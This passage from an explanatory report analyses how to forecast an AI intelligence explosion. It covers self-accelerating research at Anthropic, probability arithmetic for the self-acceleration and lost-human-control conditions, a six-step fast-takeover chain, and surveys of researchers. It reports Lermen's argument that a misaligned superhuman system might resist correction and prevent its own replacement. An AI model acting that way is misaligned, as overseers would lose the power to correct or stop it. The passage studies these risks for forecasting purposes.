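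The list includes what AI may do without approval, but not whether people can still halt it, which is where the two-condition argument most needs evidence. A timed drill, in which a company orders a full stop and outsiders check that all the work has ended, would test the third threshold much more directly. The company would lose some research time, and the result would apply only to the systems running that day.

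### Reading indicators that conflict

Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of what to do when the indicators disagree, because a reader could make a case for almost any conclusion:

- The share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to 26 per cent in six months.
- Staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive.
- The company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.
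- On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent half a year's progress or more in two months, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates.
- METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025.

Some of the conflict is only apparent. A fourfold gain in productivity and less than a doubling of progress can both be true. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes 1.6 times as fast. METR's finding and Anthropic's statement are also compatible, since METR measured how fast the models improved, whatever the cause, and Anthropic judged only the part it could attribute to AI.

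The first three figures all come from Anthropic or its staff, so they shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. The productivity estimate is also the type of self-report that METR found unreliable in its trial. METR's study had outside authors, but they relied on data from the company.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two other possible explanations for the jump on the index. Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model than its predecessors, in which case the pace could fall back once spending on computing power returns to its trend. Anthropic also calculated the score itself, perhaps using benchmarks that its models are especially good at. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at benchmarks, revenue, productivity and the price of computing power, and found similarly mixed evidence. He thought that AI had made researchers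 noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

The evidence indicates that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, most likely by less than a factor of two. People were still involved in all of that research, so the second threshold had not been crossed. The evidence doesn't settle whether the first had been, because a company just past the point of self-acceleration would have produced much the same figures that summer as one just short of it. The indicators in the list don't bear on the third threshold. The best evidence on that threshold is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems stopped when people told them to.

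Whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself is undecided, which doesn't mean that it hasn't. It would help to state in advance what would settle the question. If two or three successive generations of models each arrived sooner than the last without a matching rise in spending on chips, that would be strong evidence of such acceleration. A return to the old pace after Mythos Preview would count against it. This test is useful, but it takes most of a year.

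## Putting a probability on the two conditions

People who must plan before that evidence arrives need a forecast, and a single multiplication turns the two-condition argument into one:

P(both conditions hold) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

The last term is the probability that human control is absent, given that AI research done by AI can sustain its own acceleration. If an explosion requires both conditions, the product is the highest probability it can have. The actual probability could be lower, since a war or an energy shortage might still end the process.

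The first number should describe what AI research could do if nobody intervened. If a forecaster lowers that number because governments might step in, and then multiplies it by the chance that they don't, the forecaster has counted the same intervention twice.

### How one argument gives 0.15, 0.30 or 0.45

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the probability of self-improving AI is 0.5 and the probability that human control is absent is 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.15. But if self-improvement makes control harder to keep, the probability that control is absent might rise to 0.6 given self-improving AI, and the probability of both would then be 0.30.

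The forecaster should then check whether the original 0.3 still holds. If control is absent with probability 0.6 when the first condition holds and 0.3 when it doesn't, the overall probability is 0.45. Keeping both the 0.6 and an overall figure of 0.3 implies that people can't lose control without self-improving AI, because 0.5 × 0.6 is already 0.3. Few people would accept that after considering an economy too dependent on AI to switch it off.

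*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives reasons to expect a rise of this kind. Ten thousand automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, the gap widens another hundredfold in four years. Lermen also argues that automation favours capabilities research over safety research, because a program can easily score capabilities research.

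This is mainly a reason to think people are more likely to lose oversight. The case that they are more likely to lose the power to stop depends on Lermen's further claim that a strongly superhuman system with the wrong aims might resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

Now keep the first condition at 0.5 and change only the meaning of control.

| Second condition | First | Second, given the first | Both |
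|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody *does* stop it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Nobody *could* stop it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

One person can hold both views. The 0.9 includes the 0.3, because if nobody could stop the process, nobody does. The other 0.6 is the chance that people could stop it but let it run, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives 0.30. The 15 per cent figure therefore leaves out two thirds of the cases in which self-accelerating research goes ahead. The probability of an explosion can also be higher than 0.15, because a company can run an explosion that it has the power to end.

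### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

A longer chain can separate things that the two-condition argument lumps together. Luuk divides a fast catastrophic takeoff into six conditions, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has enough knowledge to cause a catastrophe already or does not.
3. If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly or slowly.
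4. It turns its knowledge into the access and authority that a catastrophe requires, quickly or slowly.
5. With that access and knowledge, it is competent to cause a catastrophe.
6. That competence leads to misuse quickly, eventually or never.

The fast route needs a superintelligent agent, knowledge that is sufficient or quickly acquired, quick access, competence and quick misuse.

The chain starts where the two-condition argument ends. Self-improvement could be how the agent in the first link came to exist, but the chain doesn't depend on it. The absence of human control is a single condition in the two-condition argument, but the chain divides it among several links. An agent that nobody understands might lack access to anything dangerous, and an agent with access might not want to misuse it. This division is useful because different precautions act on different links. Keeping dangerous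 information secret acts on the second and third, requiring several people to authorise an action acts on the fourth, and giving the system good aims acts on the sixth.

Luuk's conditions are jointly sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary, because one could also happen by accident, for example through a runaway experiment. Multiplying their probabilities therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of a fast catastrophe, whereas multiplying the probabilities of two necessary conditions for an explosion gives an upper bound on the probability of an explosion.

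Luuk assigns no probabilities, and readers who add their own can easily set them too low. Six links at 0.5 each multiply to 0.016, while six at 0.8 each multiply to 0.26, about 17 times as much. The fifth link should be close to 1, because Luuk's model assumes that access and knowledge together produce competence. An unsure reader might well give every link 0.5, which would roughly halve the result at the fifth link alone.

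Forecasters can also go wrong with the second and third links, because the agent needs only one of them to hold. Suppose the agent has a 0.3 chance of already knowing enough and, if it doesn't, a 0.4 chance of learning the rest quickly. The chance that at least one link holds is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58. A forecaster who multiplied 0.3 by 0.4, as if the agent needed both, would get 0.12.

### The objection to multiplying, and the reply

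A famous failed forecast followed this pattern. The statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, which makes about 2 per cent overall, according to van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy", and jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his diagnosis, which has three parts:

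- People multiply the wrong numbers. The probability of a later stage should assume that every earlier stage has happened. Even those who know this don't revise their beliefs far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
- People overlook alternative routes, so they treat some stages as required when they aren't.
- People prefer middling probabilities. With enough stages, a sceptic can therefore make anything look nearly impossible.

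Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's own estimate of the chance that cryonics works, so that people frozen after death can one day be revived. jefftk replied that each probability in the estimate had assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he was not a motivated sceptic, since he had hoped for a higher answer. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises vividly enough. But he defended the method because businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and it works much better for them than guessing the final number directly.

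The reply is right about the arithmetic. When a conclusion has several requirements, its probability is found by multiplying the probability of each requirement given the ones before it. Someone who doesn't multiply can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the result. If each of four requirements is 80 per cent likely on this basis, they may call the conclusion likely too, but its probability is only 41 per cent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that counting alternatives can also mislead. Ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a modest-sounding 10 per cent chance, give a 65 per cent chance that at least one occurs.

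The two-condition argument multiplies only two probabilities, so Yudkowsky's third problem hardly affects it. The first problem affects it considerably, because a forecaster has to estimate the second condition's probability on the assumption that AI research is already accelerating itself. In that world, ideas have not become too hard to find and the shortage of chips has not held research back. People may also have watched several rounds of self-improvement without stopping them, which is evidence about whether they will stop the next one. The second problem matters too, because AI progress could accelerate through chip production or revenue. If the first condition covers only AI doing AI research, the product omits those routes and is no longer an upper limit on the probability of an intelligence explosion.

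### What Jack Clark's 60 per cent measures

People discussing an intelligence explosion often repeat a forecast that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He sees about a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027. If 2027 ends without such a model, these figures imply a chance of about 43 per cent for 2028.

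Clark bases his case mainly on public tests of skills used in AI research. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On a test of improving small language models after their main training, the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for models that human teams had trained. Clark thinks most AI progress comes from methodical engineering and only occasionally needs a radical idea. His figure for 2027 is lower because he doesn't think AI can supply such ideas yet. If AI research isn't automated by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency.

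The forecast does not cover how fast research would then go. Clark thinks that uncreative systems could push AI forward, though more slowly than creative ones. Full automation could therefore arrive without compressing years of progress into months. The probability that an explosion follows is his number multiplied by the chance that automated research sustains its own acceleration. That chance depends on the returns to research effort. If it were 0.5, again only for illustration, the result would be 0.30. Acceleration that began before full automation would need a separate estimate.

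Someone could accept Clark's 60 per cent and still think it unlikely that people will lose the power to stop AI. The estimate is about whether a model will be *able* to build its successor, and a company might not let it. Clark discusses the danger of losing control separately, noting that a method for keeping AI systems aligned that is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation would be only about 61 per cent accurate after 500 generations.

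### Interviews with 25 researchers

Clark's view is that of one person at a company that is trying to automate its research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who were the ones who agreed out of 182 invited. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI might speed up AI research, what would count as a milestone, how companies would use such systems and what governments should do.

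Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 interviews contained doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often a shortage of computing power. So at least 11 people must have considered automation a leading risk while doubting that growth would be explosive. These views are compatible, because many of them worried that automation would speed up every other danger or that institutions would adapt too slowly, and either could happen without an explosion. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore can't be used as a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

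Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying that they had watched progress at first hand and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics attributed it to the companies' need to impress investors.

The study gives little help with the second condition, partly because of how it defined an explosion. Participants were told that past a certain point the process "no longer requires human intervention", which some may have taken to mean that people can't intervene. The appendix describes growth "beyond our comprehension", which makes the loss of oversight part of the definition. One professor, however, expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could do the whole research cycle, and expected companies to try to remove them. If he is right, the absence of oversight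 should be much more likely once the first condition is met.

Field and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and others through personal contacts, so the sample wasn't random. One author coded the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews took place before the break-ins and pauses of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

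### Surveys that ask about explosion and control separately

AI Impacts comes closest to asking about both conditions. In its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), it asked about an explosion and also about the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the latter question was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

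The newest round, with answers from December 2024, has a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the team that ran the survey thinks it probably under-represents people at frontier companies.

Multiplying the survey's figure for an explosion by its figure for disempowerment would be a mistake. The disempowerment figure isn't conditional on an explosion, so it includes disasters that have nothing to do with self-improvement. It also covers only outcomes as bad and as lasting as extinction, so it leaves out cases such as a month in which a company can't stop its systems.

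Other published forecasts leave similar gaps:

| Forecast | What it asks or claims | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, October 2026 | When self-improving AI will exist, and whether it could plausibly be a major risk within five years | Whether progress would be explosive, and whether people could stop it |
| Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 researchers and experts | The chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | Whether an explosion comes first |
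| Christiano's warning of September 2026 | A "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon | A number, and whether an explosion comes first |

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 per cent of respondents to a Cybernews poll thought recursive self-improvement already existed, so many of them must have defined it fairly broadly. In the same poll, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. This figure is the share of respondents who chose that answer, not the probability of disaster. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the Swedish survey combines extinction and loss of control in one question, so its result can't be separated into a figure for each. Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s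 human extinction warning*, reports a warning from Christiano that concerns only the second condition.

It would be better to ask forecasters how likely the second condition is if the first is met. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with a similar structure, in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) were asked how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change if certain hypothetical results came in. A survey on the two conditions could ask, "If AI research became ten times as fast within two years, how likely is it that nobody could halt it?"

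### Questions to ask before comparing forecasts

Clark's 60 per cent and the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent may look like a sixfold disagreement, but one person could hold both views without contradiction. Before setting any two forecasts side by side, a reader should ask:

- What exactly has to happen? Small changes of wording matter a great deal. In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but an even chance only by 2098 that every occupation could be automated.
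- Does the forecast concern what AI will be able to do, or what people will let it do?
- By what date? A probability for 2028 and one for 2050 can differ widely without any disagreement.
- Does it require a particular speed of progress, and for how long?
- Which kind of control would be absent, who would have lost it, and could they regain it?
- Is the probability of losing control an overall figure, or does it assume that AI research is already accelerating itself?
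- Does it already allow for people stepping in? The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey. Their question included the word "unimpeded", which may explain part of the difference, although people who attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than most.
- Is the number a probability at all? The Forecasting Research Institute had to clarify a figure of 23 per cent for rapid AI progress by 2030, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records. It was the share of panel members whom the average expert expected to choose that scenario in 2030, not the chance of its happening.
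- When did people answer? AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered 21 months earlier, before most of the evidence about automated AI research existed.
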